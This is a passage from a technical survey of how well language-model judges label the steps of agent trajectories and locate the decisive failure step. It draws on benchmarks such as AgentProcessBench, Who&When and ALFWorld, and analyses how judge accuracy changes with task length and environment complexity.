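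GPT-5.6-Sol was lenient when judging feasibility, as the judges of tool-using agents were. It marked only 5.1% of the cases as infeasible, whereas people marked 15.3%. If these shares and its macro-F1 describe the same steps, it caught about one infeasible case in five and wrongly rejected about 2% of the feasible ones. Its accuracy would then be about 86%, but its $J$ only about 0.19. Reasoning made the judge worse. With reasoning switched off, the same calculation gives a $J$ of about 0.30, but accuracy is still about 86%, so comparing accuracy alone would miss the difference.

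More reasoning mostly helped the largest model judge progress, but its macro-F1 was 69.5% with reasoning off, 65.2% at the low setting and 74.7% at the highest. Wang and colleagues think a small reasoning budget may cut the model off before it reaches any conclusion.

When judging which subgoals an agent had completed by the end, GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with the annotators on 94.1% of them, and the human reviewer agreed on 95.6%. A developer who rewarded completed subgoals would therefore get much more reliable labels than one who rewarded every step that seemed to make progress, but most steps would get no reward of their own.

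### Decision models

The cheapest judges are decision models. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used one, Jev, to score the steps of agents in ALFWorld and a simulated web shop. Jev receives the task, a log of actions and results, and one question per step: did this step make progress towards completing the task? For ALFWorld, the question specifies that a useful new move counts as progress and that an action doesn't count if it is repeated, has no effect or involves an object the task doesn't need.

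Scoring a fifty-step episode takes a few seconds. The scoring calls for a whole training run cost less than $20 and took under 2% of the training time. A run has 150 rounds of 128 attempts each, so scoring cost about a tenth of a cent per attempt. Wang and colleagues paid about 5 cents per attempt for their smallest judge and 82 cents for their largest, both at the highest reasoning setting, although those judges had to process screenshots.

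Some evidence on the quality of the scores comes from tasks that an untrained agent failed in all eight attempts. Steps that went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up a fifth of the steps but nearly all of the highest-scoring tenth. In one of these attempts, Jev gave high scores to opening the fridge and picking up the potato, and near-zero scores to commands that did nothing.

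This is encouraging, but a simple rule could produce much the same ranking, because going somewhere new is usually better than issuing a command that has no effect. The harder question is whether a judge can distinguish a sensible new move from a pointless one. The log also ends with a line stating whether the attempt succeeded, so Jev's input includes the outcome when it scores each step. Fan, Zheng and colleagues accept this because the outcome is known during training and the scores only need to divide the credit among the steps.

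### Naming the step that caused the failure

*Failure attribution* is a narrower task than labelling every step. The judge reads the log of a failed attempt and must name the one decisive step. Researchers developed the task mainly for debugging systems in which several language-model agents work together. For example, one agent might plan, another browse the web and a third check the results.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task with a dataset called Who&When. They define the decisive step by what would have happened if the agent had got it right. Let $\tau$ be a failed attempt, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same attempt with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted accordingly. The decisive step is

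$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \tau^{(t)} \text{ succeeds}\,\}$$

or the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the attempt. In attempt C from the knife task, that is putting the dirty knife in the drawer. The failed wash in attempt A is a mistake but not a decisive one, since the agent went on to succeed.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failure logs. They imagined how the corrected attempts would go instead of running them, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases at first. The team then tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o. In *all at once*, the model reads the entire log and picks one step as the mistake. In *step by step*, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In *binary search*, it chooses which half of the log contains the mistake and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

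| Share of logs with the right step named | Short logs, correct answer given | Short logs, no answer given | Long logs, correct answer given | Long logs, no answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The short logs have at most ten steps and the long ones up to 130. When the model did not know the correct answer to the agents' task, all three methods did worse on the short logs than picking a step at random. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer and was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. With the all-at-once prompt, however, the model chose a step within five steps of the decisive one in 43% of the long logs.

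The study's abstract reports 53.5% accuracy for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step, but the figures come from different methods. Judges named the agent most accurately when they read everything at once, and the step most accurately when they went step by step.

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five commercial models from 2026 on logs from the same dataset.

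| Judge | Short logs (9 steps on average) | Long logs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The best scores are about twice as high as GPT-4o's best on the short logs and more than four times as high on the long ones. The ranking of the models means little, because the test sets probably contained only 63 short logs and 28 long ones (all the scores are multiples of 1/63 or 1/28). On the long logs, Opus 4.8 would be ahead of Opus 5 by a single log, and its score of 39.3% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Naming the responsible agent is still much easier, and Opus 5 did so correctly for 82% of the long logs.

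All of these scores are below the 65.8% first-error accuracy of the best judge on AgentProcessBench. This is partly because every log in a failure-attribution test contains a decisive mistake, so a judge gets no points for recognising a clean attempt. The judge also has to distinguish the decisive mistake from any harmless ones before it.

Training can improve small models, but not reliably. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, had several differently prompted copies of a model review its attributions, then fine-tuned the model on the copies' comments. On short logs from Who&When, with the all-at-once prompt, accuracy rose from 19% to 38% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from 12% to 31% for GPT-4o, but stayed at 24% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The trained models still seem to score below the 2026 commercial models used with a prompt alone,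 though the scores come from different samples of the same logs.

Finding the first mistake is hard partly because the logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. They recorded 220 new failures with all inputs included, from two multi-agent systems and one single agent that writes software. A judge that could look up parts of the log as needed named the right step in 17% of cases when given only the outputs and 30% when given the full record. Its score rose to 33% when it could also rerun the system from a suspected step to see whether a correction helped.

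Chen and colleagues' results also weaken the advice to prompt judges step by step. On these logs, the judge found 28% of the decisive steps with the all-at-once prompt and 17% with the step-by-step prompt. They think the longer inputs towards the end of the step-by-step process overwhelmed the model. The best way to prompt a judge apparently depends on the logs and the model.

The judge was much better at finding late mistakes than early ones in one of the three systems, Magentic-One, in which a central planner directs several specialised agents. It found 52% of the decisive mistakes that occurred in the last third of the log, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Early mistakes in this system tend to be poor plans, which cause no visible trouble until much later. A judge that misses one will penalise the agent for the step where the trouble appeared. In the other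 two systems, accuracy was about the same wherever the mistake occurred.

### When several steps are to blame

All these tests assume that each failure has one decisive step, but they don't all define that step the same way. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, fails to catch the error at step 5. Zhang and colleagues would choose step 3, because correcting it would have made the attempt succeed. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5, because the system could still have recovered until then. A judge that gives the same sensible answer on both benchmarks will be marked wrong on one of them.

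*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that most failures have several reasonable explanations. For example, if an agent starts writing code before searching the web, someone who would have searched first sees a mistake, but someone who accepts either order does not. Three experts marked every step they thought contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs, without being told what a correct approach would look like. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. So when one expert marked a step, the chance that a given colleague had also marked it was only about 48%.

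The researchers then scored language models on how well they ranked the steps. Each model analysed a log three times, and its ranking put the steps it blamed most often first. The nDCG score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the steps that most experts marked come first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs, where a random ranking gets 0.31, and 0.44 on long logs, where a random ranking gets 0.13. In and colleagues conclude that the earlier poor results came more from assuming a single correct answer than from any inability of the models.

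That conclusion is too strong. The models in Zheng and colleagues' test did far better than GPT-4o on logs from the old single-answer benchmark, so much of the original problem was the model. Long logs also remain much harder to judge than short ones under the new scoring. The experts disagreed partly because they had so little guidance. AgentProcessBench's annotators had far more and agreed on 89% of steps, although that figure includes many steps that nobody would dispute.

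The objection is a good reason not to read a score of 50% as a failure rate of 50%, since some of the "wrong" answers name a step that a competent engineer would also have blamed. The objection matters less for step rewards, because a judge that labels every step can mark both the invented fact and the careless check as bad.

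## How accuracy changes as environments become more complex

Judges identify the decisive mistake less often in long logs than in short ones, and this is still true of newer methods. *DeFA* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, identifies the mistake in 45.8% of the Who&When logs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Length may not explain this difference, because most of the short logs come from automatically generated systems and the long ones from hand-built systems, which could be harder to judge for other reasons. *FALAT* (2026) splits the logs by origin and finds a similar gap. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4 identifies the right step in 38.8% of logs from generated systems and 18.9% of logs from hand-built ones.

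### What complexity consists of

At least six things can make an environment more complex, and each can change without the others.

| What varies | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | A question takes three searches | A customer's request takes fifteen steps |
| Length of the record | Each search returns a sentence | Each search returns a whole web page |
| Hidden state | Every object is in view | The knife could be in any of ten closed drawers |
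| Ordered subgoals | Two errands work in either order | The agent has to find the knife, then wash it, then put it away |
| Tools and rules | A maze allows four moves | A support desk has dozens of tools and a refund policy |
| Open-endedness | Only one function call is correct | Many different searches could lead to the answer |

A long attempt can be easy to judge, as when an agent opens the same empty drawer fifteen times. But a support agent can break a refund rule in its first step, and a judge will catch this only if it considers the whole policy. None of the comparisons below isolates one of the six factors, so each result also depends on the others that changed.

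### Four sets of tasks

Fan and colleagues report judges' accuracy separately for the four task sets in AgentProcessBench.

| | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per attempt | 3.6 | 6.5 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
| Step accuracy: Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with reasoning | 75.8% | 79.7% | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| Step accuracy: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 70.0% | 53.1% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
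| Step accuracy: Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 58.6% | 35.8% | 65.0% | 57.9% |
| First-error accuracy: Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with reasoning | 70.4% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| First-error accuracy: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 64.8% | 46.4% | 35.2% | 61.6% |
| First-error accuracy: Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 59.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 38.0% |

The sets differ in several ways at once. In HotpotQA, the agent searches a stored copy of Wikipedia. In GAIA, it has Google, a web browser and a command line for reading files, so it takes more steps, uses more tools and has more ways to reach an answer. BFCL and τ²-Bench take even more steps than GAIA but give the agent a fixed set of tools. τ²-Bench also adds a company policy and a user who can make new requests during the task.

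Fan and colleagues conclude from the first two sets that complex tasks make errors harder to locate, especially for small judges. Qwen3-4B's step accuracy was 23 points lower on GAIA than on HotpotQA, and its first-error accuracy was 30 points lower. Gemini's step accuracy was 4 points higher on GAIA, and its first-error accuracy was 5 points lower. The number of steps can't fully explain these differences, because attempts in τ²-Bench are more than twice as long as those in GAIA, yet all 20 judges in the study label steps more accurately in τ²-Bench.

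### What approving everything would score

GAIA also has the largest share of bad steps, and judges tend to approve too much. A lenient judge would lose accuracy there even if it judged each kind of step as well as before. The natural yardstick is a judge that labels every step +1. Fan and colleagues do not report its accuracy, but their figures allow an estimate:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{n_f k_f c_f + n_s k_s c_s}{n_f k_f + n_s k_s}$$

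Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $k$ is the average number of steps in each, and $c$ is the share of steps that people labelled +1. The subscript $f$ stands for failed attempts and $s$ for successful ones. For GAIA this gives

$$\frac{167 \times 7.8 \times 0.271 + 83 \times 4.0 \times 0.809}{167 \times 7.8 + 83 \times 4.0} \approx 0.38$$

| | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
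| Attempts that succeeded | 64% | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Estimated accuracy of approving everything | 53% | 38% | 77% | 66% |
| Judges that do better, out of 20 | 17 | 16 | 3 | 12 |
| Share of the remaining errors that Gemini avoids | 48% | 67% | 22% | 51% |

The estimate assumes that the published percentages are shares of all steps in a group of attempts, not averages of each attempt's share. The same figures imply about 8,670 steps in total, 2% more than the benchmark contains, so the results are approximate.

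The sets rank differently when judges are compared with blanket approval, which means approving every step. Most judges have their lowest raw scores on GAIA, but Gemini improves most on blanket approval there. Raw scores on BFCL are high, but only the two versions of Gemini and Kimi-K2.5 with reasoning beat blanket approval there. The other 17 judges may still tell good steps from bad ones to some extent, since a judge with a positive $J$ can have lower accuracy than one that approves everything. BFCL still seems harder than its raw scores suggest. Li and colleagues' judges also did worst on BFCL when they had to choose between two actions.

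Wan and colleagues avoided this problem in their computer-use benchmark by reporting F1 for the error steps instead of accuracy. Only about one step in ten is an error, so a model that approved every step would be about 90% accurate.

The yardstick also limits how much of the decline from HotpotQA to GAIA can come from the mix of steps. Suppose a judge labels a share $a$ of the +1 steps correctly and a share $b$ of all the others, and that both shares stay the same from one set to the next. If the share of +1 steps goes from $g_1$ to $g_2$, its accuracy changes by

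$$(g_2 - g_1)(a - b)$$

The share of +1 steps falls by 15 points. If a judge correctly labels a fraction $a$ of the +1 steps and a fraction $b$ of the others, this change alone lowers its accuracy by $15(a - b)$ points. The drop reaches its maximum of 15 points only if the judge labels every step +1. A judge that correctly labels 80% of the +1 steps and 30% of the others would lose 7.5 points.

Qwen3-4B lost 22.8 points. The change in the mix of steps can explain at most about 15 of those points, so at least a third of the decline must come from labelling the same kinds of step less accurately. The share is probably larger, because the 15-point limit assumes a judge that approves every step, and Qwen3-4B does not. Eight of the 20 judges lost more than 15 points, all of them open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Eleven lost less, so the mix could account for their whole decline.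 Gemini with reasoning gained accuracy, although the change in mix should have lowered a lenient judge's accuracy, so it must have labelled GAIA's steps somewhat better than HotpotQA's.

A larger share of the decline in first-error accuracy could be an artefact, because even a poor judge gets credit for passing attempts without errors, and GAIA probably has fewer of those. The share of successful attempts drops by 31 points from HotpotQA to GAIA, while first-error accuracy drops by 30 points for Qwen3-4B and 31 for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest judge in the study. Llama-3.2-3B labels only 22.5% of GAIA's steps correctly but still gets 27.6% in first-error accuracy, presumably by passing error-free attempts. Successful attempts can contain mistakes, so the drops do not have to match, but these figures suggest that the weak judges located few errors in either set.

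Gemini's smaller decline could have the same cause. Suppose 60% of HotpotQA attempts and 30% of GAIA attempts were clean. A judge that correctly assessed 77% of clean attempts and 60% of flawed ones in both sets would match Gemini's scores of 70% on HotpotQA and 65% on GAIA, even though it was equally good at finding mistakes in both.

Comparing two versions of one judge on the same attempts avoids this problem, because both versions judge the same mix of steps. Reasoning raised Gemini's first-error accuracy by less than half a point on HotpotQA, but by 12 points on GAIA, 23 on BFCL and 8 on τ²-Bench. Kimi-K2.5 gained 16 points on τ²-Bench and less than 4 on each of the other sets. This is better evidence that some tasks are harder to judge. The pattern does not hold for every judge, though, since the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 scored 8 points lower on BFCL than the base version.

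### The longest attempts in each set

Fan and colleagues also scored the judges on the longest quarter of attempts in each set. On these attempts, step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Gemini's accuracy declined substantially without reasoning but less with it.

This comparison keeps the type of task the same, but long attempts fail more often than short ones because a failing agent tends to keep trying. About 59 of the 250 GAIA attempts, close to a quarter, have eight or more steps. About 52 of those 59 (88%) failed, compared with 67% of all GAIA attempts. Failed attempts contain many more bad steps, so a lenient judge would be less accurate on the longest quarter even if length didn't affect its judgement.

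In BFCL, the pattern is reversed. An attempt ends as soon as the agent does anything other than call a tool, which cuts many failures short. About 20 of the roughly 31 BFCL attempts with 16 or more steps succeeded, a higher share than in the set as a whole. Bad steps could hardly explain a decline in accuracy on those attempts, so results for BFCL alone would be the most useful, but the published ranges do not separate the four sets.

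First-error accuracy would fall as attempts get longer in any case. A judge that knows an attempt contains a mistake and guesses at random where it began is right one time in four with four steps, and one time in sixteen with sixteen. Accuracy also depends on where the first error occurs. In HotpotQA and GAIA, agents often go wrong at the first step, for instance with a badly formed search command, while in τ²-Bench the first error usually comes later.

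### One judge in three environments

*TRIAGE* includes a small audit that uses the same judge and instructions in three environments: ALFWorld, WebShop (the simulated web shop) and Search-QA, in which the agent searches for information and then answers a question. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering, sorted the 135 hand-labelled steps into the four roles. Its input included at most eleven steps at a time, so the input was not much longer for long attempts than for short ones.

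| | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Steps | 62 | 30 | 43 |
| Judge chose the annotators' role | 47 (76%) | 17 (57%) | 42 (98%) |
| $J$, with decisive and exploratory steps counted as good | about 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The last row, calculated from the individual labels, shows that the judge was better at separating good steps from bad ones than at naming the exact role. In at least ten of the 15 ALFWorld disagreements, the judge and the annotators chose different roles but agreed on whether the step was good or bad. For example, annotators called a walk to the sink decisive progress because the agent was carrying the butter knife it had to wash, while the judge called the walk exploration.

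In ALFWorld, the judge agreed with the annotators more often on longer attempts. They agreed on 67% of steps in the six-step attempt, 73% in the 22-step attempt, and 79% in the 34-step attempt. In the longest attempt, the agent looked into the same fridge 15 times, and the judge labelled 14 of those looks correctly.

The judge did worst in WebShop, and a few actions account for much of its poor accuracy there. It labelled all six clicks on "buy now" as regressions, including the two that completed the task. It was right only about the click that bought the wrong product. In both successful attempts, the agent clicked "buy now" again after the purchase. The judge could see those later clicks, which may have made the first one look like part of a pointless series. The judge was also too lenient with the agent that bought a Christmas mat instead of a desk, calling two of its clicks on the mat's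 options decisive progress.

The Search-QA result is less impressive than it looks, because a simple rule would also get 42 of the 43 steps right. Each attempt is two or three searches followed by an answer. The rule labels every new search as exploration, every exact repeat as a regression, and the answer according to whether it was marked correct. The judge was not supposed to know which answers were marked correct, but the reply the agent received after answering may have revealed it. The judge labelled one answer a regression even though it correctly named Wilhelm Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics. The checking program had marked that answer wrong, probably because of its wording.

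The audit also scored the judge on each role. Reasoning raised its F1 from 29% to 86% for regressions in successful attempts, and from 90% to 95% for useful exploration in failed attempts. So reasoning helped most where a bad step had no effect on the result. But all 35 regressions in successful attempts come from three attempts, and 15 of them are looks into the same fridge, so that F1 score mostly measures whether a judge notices repetition.

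None of the nine failed attempts contains a step that the annotators called decisive progress, so the audit cannot test whether the judge would recognise a sound step in an attempt that later fails, such as finding the knife before putting it away dirty. That gap matters more in complex environments, where an agent can make a lot of progress before it fails. The researchers also chose the ALFWorld and WebShop attempts to show a range of outcomes. Those attempts came from a trained policy and the Search-QA attempts from an untrained one, so the three columns differ in more than the environment.

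### Six more environments, with an older judge

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared more environments, but used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as the judge. Current judges are far stronger, so the accuracy levels are mainly of historical interest, though the differences between environments may still be informative.

The judge saw two partial attempts at the same task and had to choose the one closer to completion. The reference answers came from an existing benchmark in which people had divided each task into subgoals, and the researchers used only pairs whose progress differed by more than 30% of the task. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers also tested a reward model of the same size, which they had trained on ALFWorld, WebShop and a game of science experiments, but not on any of the environments below.

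| Environment | Average turns | Types of action | Prompted judge | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4.3 | 4 | 65.8% | 94.7% |
| ToolQuery (looking up weather, films and papers) | 5 | 15 | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| ToolOperation (editing to-do lists and spreadsheets) | 6 | 16 | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a simulated space) | 10 | 8 | 65.7% | 77.0% |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 20 | 150 | 46.0% | 64.9% |
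| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 20 | 8 | 70.7% | 65.4% |

The number of turns does not predict accuracy. Jericho's text adventures and PDDL's planning puzzles both take about 20 turns, but the judge was 25 points more accurate on PDDL, which has 8 types of action compared with Jericho's 150. A larger choice of actions may make judging harder, but the text adventures also hide more from the player and have less explicit rules.

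The two tool environments, ToolQuery and ToolOperation, are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the table. They have almost the same number of turns and types of action, but the judge scored 81% on ToolQuery and 42% on ToolOperation. The obvious difference is that agents in ToolQuery only look things up, while agents in ToolOperation change things. Changes may be harder to judge because the judge has to work out what each one did, such as how an edit affected a spreadsheet, and the record may not show the result. This explanation is a guess, and ToolOperation has only 40 test tasks.

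Xia and colleagues suggest that prompted judges do better on tool tasks because these are less complex and have fewer options to search. This explanation fits ToolQuery but not ToolOperation, where the judge did worse than chance. Training raised accuracy in four of the six environments but lowered it in ToolQuery and PDDL, the two where the prompted judge was most accurate.

### Records of more than 32,000 tokens

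Judges' accuracy fell most steeply with length in a test of whole attempts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, collected 1,171 pairs of attempts by tool-using agents and asked judges to pick the better one in each. The pairs cover refusing unsafe requests, recognising that no available tool will help, planning, and recovering from errors. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance.

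Few pairs can be in that last group, because only two unusually long attempts together exceed 32,000 tokens. The longest single attempt in the collection is 29,622 tokens, and the averages for the various problems range from about 1,200 to 6,600. Comparing pairs also requires reading two attempts at once, which judging single steps does not. The reward models that scored each attempt separately declined in accuracy more gradually.

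Accuracy follows a different pattern when length is measured in turns instead of tokens. General-purpose judges averaged 60% accuracy on pairs with up to five turns, 72% on those with 16 to 20, and 66% on those with more than 30. The score for short pairs is probably low because many of them test whether the agent avoids calling a tool when it needs none. Attempts in these tests average only 2.2 turns, and judges often prefer an agent that calls a tool unnecessarily.

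Comparing easy and hard planning tasks keeps the subject the same. The twelve general-purpose judges' accuracy fell by about 10 points on average from easy to hard tasks, in both single-request and multi-turn conversations. The hard tasks have both more steps and more constraints, so this comparison still doesn't show which of the two lowers accuracy. Some strong models lost far more accuracy than others. In the multi-turn conversations, GPT-5 fell from 64% to 46%, while Qwen-Plus stayed at about 68%.

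The reference labels may also become less reliable as tasks become more complex. When two people checked a sample of the pairs, their agreement (kappa) was 0.86 for safety refusals but 0.71 for planning. Fan and colleagues' annotators also agreed less on GAIA and τ²-Bench in the pilot studies. Some of a judge's apparent drop in accuracy on complex tasks could therefore be disagreement that would also occur between two people.

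Accuracy does not always drop at 32,000 tokens. The computer-use records that Wang and colleagues gave to GPT-5.6 averaged about 145,000 tokens, most of them probably screenshots. The largest model was still nearly as reliable as people at telling which subgoals the agent had completed, but much worse at telling whether a step had made progress, so what a judge is asked can matter more than the length of the record.

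### The missing experiment

It is well established that small judges label steps less accurately on GAIA than on HotpotQA, and that the number of steps alone does not determine accuracy. The evidence does not show how much length, tools, hidden state and open-endedness each contribute to the difference. Measuring this would require placing the same mistake in environments that differ in only one respect.

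*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) provides much of what this would take. A scripted agent handles requests at a simulated support desk without making mistakes, and a program then changes one step in some of its attempts. All 400 attempts therefore have exact labels, and every faulty one has a clean counterpart. Mohammadi takes the share of faulty attempts that the judge flags and subtracts the share of clean attempts that it flags, which is $J$ for whole attempts instead of steps.

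A 14-billion-parameter judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of faults that had left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It could not have detected these faults from that information, and it flagged the clean counterparts just as often, so subtracting the flag rate for clean attempts leaves a detection rate of about zero. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean attempts.

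A perfect score at one simple support desk doesn't show how accurate a model would be in harder environments, but the same method could test this. Researchers could insert the same fault and then add harmless steps, pad the tools' replies with irrelevant text, hide part of the customer's account, or lengthen the policy, changing one of these at a time. With one fault per attempt, extra steps would lower the share of bad steps, so researchers should report $J$ for individual steps rather than accuracy. Open-endedness would be the hardest to vary, because when a task has many acceptable solutions, inserting a fault no longer guarantees a worse attempt.

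## Why judges mislabel steps and what reduces the errors

A judge that hasn't worked out where each move leads may well reward the wrong one. Suppose an agent has to put a clean knife in a drawer and is holding a dirty one. It has to go to the sink first, but going to the drawer looks right because the task mentions a drawer. Judges also mislabel steps because of the question they are asked, because they learned from a labeller that consistently missed something, and because the record leaves out facts they need.

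### When the consequence comes later

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, tested the decision model Jev on this problem in ALFWorld. They replayed games that a hand-written program had completed successfully, and at each step Jev chose the next command from those the game would accept. A choice counted as correct if it served the same purpose as the program's command, for example by using a different sink.

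Some steps, such as washing the knife, complete part of the task. Others, such as walking to the sink with a dirty knife, only prepare for a later step, and choosing these correctly requires a prediction. The researchers divided the preparatory steps by whether a correct command names an object or place from the task description.

| Kind of step | Jev's accuracy, familiar rooms | Jev's accuracy, new rooms | Random choice |
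|---|---|---|---|
| Takes, cleans or puts away an object | 93% | 96% | 4% |
| Prepares for a later step, and a correct command names something in the task | 99% | 95% | 7–8% |
| Prepares for a later step, and only wrong commands name something in the task | 36% | 43% | 4% |

"Familiar" rooms come from ALFWorld's training data, but Jev was not trained on that data for this test. In the third row, Jev chose a command that merely echoed the task 56% of the time in familiar rooms. With the dirty knife in hand, it gave "go to drawer 1" a probability of 0.60 and "go to sinkbasin 1" only 0.17.

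The errors fell when a program predicted the result of each command. Before each decision, the program ran every permitted command in a copy of the game, then added to each option the game's reply and any commands that would become possible next. The option of going to the sink now included the fact that the agent could wash the knife there, and that option's probability rose to 0.83. Accuracy on the difficult preparatory steps rose from 36% to 79%.

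When Jev played whole games in new rooms, it solved 42 of 134 without the simulated results and 116 with them. A rule that counted words shared with the task solved only 18 with the same results, so the results did not simply give the answer away.

Jev sometimes chooses the wrong command even when it can name the next subgoal. When the task was worded "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer", Jev always named the next subgoal correctly if asked separately, but chose the right command only 68% of the time. Adding its own answer to the prompt raised this to 86%. When the task was worded "put a clean butterknife in drawer", Jev named the right subgoal only 33% of the time, so its own answer was less useful. Adding the correct subgoal raised its accuracy on these steps from 6% to 92%.

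These results are about choosing an action and apply only partly to judging one. A judge that works after the attempt has ended can read what the action led to, which is much of what the copied game supplied. A judge that sees the record only up to the action still has to predict its results. Even the full record shows only the path the agent took, so to decide whether another command would have been better, a judge must still predict what that command would have done.

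Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested the same models in both roles. They collected 116 moments in ALFWorld when the agent had reached the destination with an object it still needed to clean, heat or cool. Jev put 14.6% of its probability for the next action on moves towards making that change. When the researchers shortened the goal from "put a heated mug on the side table" to "heat a mug", this rose to 77.6%. The probability also rose for five other models. A reminder to consider dependencies between the requirements hardly helped, changing success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 points.

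The researchers then had the six models judge the first action from such moments in runs that later succeeded. Jev gave an average score of 0.41 when it was shown the record up to that point and 0.59 when it was shown the whole attempt. All six models gave higher scores when shown the whole attempt.

Since every run succeeded, the rise could partly be a general bonus for success, but one run suggests another cause as well. In that run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back.

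| Action | Score from the record up to the action | With the game's reply added | With the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

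The game's immediate reply made Jev more confident in the mistake, presumably because the mug was now where the task required it. Seeing the later steps corrected most of this. The score for opening the microwave rose from the lowest in the table to the highest, and the score for the useless second look stayed low although the run succeeded. But even with the whole attempt in view, Jev scored putting the cold mug away above going to the microwave, so a training method that used these scores would still favour the mistake over one of the steps that repaired it.

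### What the judge is asked

A judge that can see the whole attempt may still give nearly every step the same score if the question is about the attempt rather than the step. Liu, Zhu and colleagues asked Jev two questions about each action in 462 ALFWorld attempts: how likely the agent was to complete the task in its remaining moves after taking the action, and whether the action contributed usefully to the goal. They compared actions that achieved a subgoal with actions that changed nothing and revealed nothing new.

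| Jev's average score | Will the task succeed? | Did the action help? |
|---|---|---|
| Action achieved a subgoal | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other actions | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Action did nothing | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Within the same attempt, useful actions scored an average of 0.05 higher than useless ones with the first question and 0.36 higher with the second. The gap grew because the useless actions scored lower, while the useful ones scored about the same. This matters for judges that tend to approve too much.

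The first question is about what Xi and colleagues call the promise of a step. Promise is worth estimating when the judge doesn't know how the attempt ends. Once the judge has read the ending, the answer is the same for every action in the attempt, so the step reward just repeats the outcome reward.

The researchers also ranked the actions in each attempt by score. If an attempt had four actions that achieved a subgoal, for example, they counted how many were among the four highest-scoring. Attempts had two to eight such actions, and asking whether the action helped found more of them at every number, by 8 to 16 points. This lead is more informative than the share found, because even a random ranking finds a larger share when more of the attempt's actions are useful.

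Judges still make many errors when asked the better question. The next table shows the results for five other judges that saw the whole attempt and answered whether each action helped. The last column gives the same count for the lowest-scoring actions and the useless ones.

| Judge | Subgoal-achieving actions found | Useless actions found |
|---|---|---|
| Decider v1.2, a decision model built on Qwen3.8-27B | 63.5% | 42.9% |
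| Qwen3.8-27B, using its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" | 58.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing down a score | 50.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT Decisions, a decision model built on GPT-6 Luna | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing down a score | 45.9% | 21.6% |

Even the best of these judges ranked more than a third of the subgoal-achieving actions too low. Qwen found more than twice as many useless actions when the researchers used its internal probabilities instead of a score it wrote out. Written scores may often be round numbers that tie, which would make a ranking less precise, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

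**Knowing the outcome may bias the labels.** A judge that knows how an attempt ended might rate every step of a success as good and every step of a failure as bad. Step rewards would then add little to the outcome reward. Liu, Zhu and colleagues hid the environment's success labels from the judge, but a reader can often infer success from the last few lines of the record.

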